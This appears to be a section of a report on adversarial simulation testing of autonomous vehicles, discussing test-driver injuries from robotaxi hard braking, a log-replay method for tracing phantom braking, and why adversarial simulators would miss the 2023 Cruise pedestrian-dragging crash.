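Crash statistics miss people who are hurt when a car brakes or swerves without hitting anything. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking or swerving by vehicles from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, caused at least 24 test drivers' injuries in 2024 and 2025. The injuries included whiplash and sprains. The news site TechCrunch obtained the figures, which come from the US workplace safety agency. The comparison by Teoh and colleagues also excludes these cases because it covers only cars without a driver on board.

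The 24 injuries can't be turned into a rate without the distance driven or the number of test drivers. The cars may also have been running experimental software that was not ready to drive without supervision. The injuries still show that unnecessary or excessive braking can hurt people, so a company can't measure safety by collisions alone.

The reported incidents of hard braking don't point to training against hostile traffic over other causes, though such training can teach a planner to expect trouble everywhere. Zoox's test drivers said that their cars brake hard when the software detects something that isn't there, and sometimes when the whole system shuts down. Both seem to be faults in perception or reliability rather than behavior a planner learned from an adversary. In one Waymo case, the car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. Braking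 was surely right, though braking earlier and more gently might have prevented the injury.

A company could investigate the cause of phantom braking by replaying the recorded sensor data to two versions of the software, one trained with an adversary and one without. Log replay is suitable here despite its usual limitation, because the company only needs to see whether the car starts to brake, and the recording is accurate up to that moment. If both versions brake for the same phantom obstacle, the adversary didn't cause the problem. If only the co-trained version brakes, that is good evidence that the adversary did, provided the versions don't differ in other ways.

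### A crash that most adversaries would miss

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). An engineering review by the consultancy Exponent found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

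An adversary that controls only vehicles could in theory have started this sequence by driving into a pedestrian, but many designs prevent or discourage this. AdvSim doesn't allow its attacking vehicle to hit other road users, and STRIVE discourages it, because such collisions usually indicate an unrealistic scenario. Even without such a rule, the simulator would have to model how a person moves after being hit. Simulators that represent pedestrians as moving shapes with a position and a speed can't do this convincingly.

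The most serious failure came after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. Most of the adversaries described in this report receive their full reward at the first collision, and the episode typically ends there. The driver then gets no training in what to do after a collision, and the adversary gets no extra reward for finding crashes with a dangerous aftermath. A simulator that supplied exact positions would also have hidden the fault, because the software would have been given the pedestrian's location.

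Filtering out unsolvable scenarios might have removed the case as well. If no driver could have avoided the first impact, a filter that defines success as avoiding a collision would discard the scenario, and a regret-based reward that counted only collisions would be zero. If the reward also counted the harm done after the impact, a driver that stayed still would do much better than one that pulled over. The scenario would then have high regret, and the adversary would be rewarded for finding it.

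An adversary could therefore have exposed this fault, but only in a simulator that continues after a collision, gives the car realistic sensor data about a person underneath it, and lets the adversary control pedestrians as well as vehicles. Engineers would have had to think of these requirements before the crash. Now they can build the scenario by hand and let an adversary vary details such as where the person lies or which part of the car hits her. The EU rules encourage this kind of learning by requiring manufacturers to report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios from the road, and how they dealt with any serious new problem.
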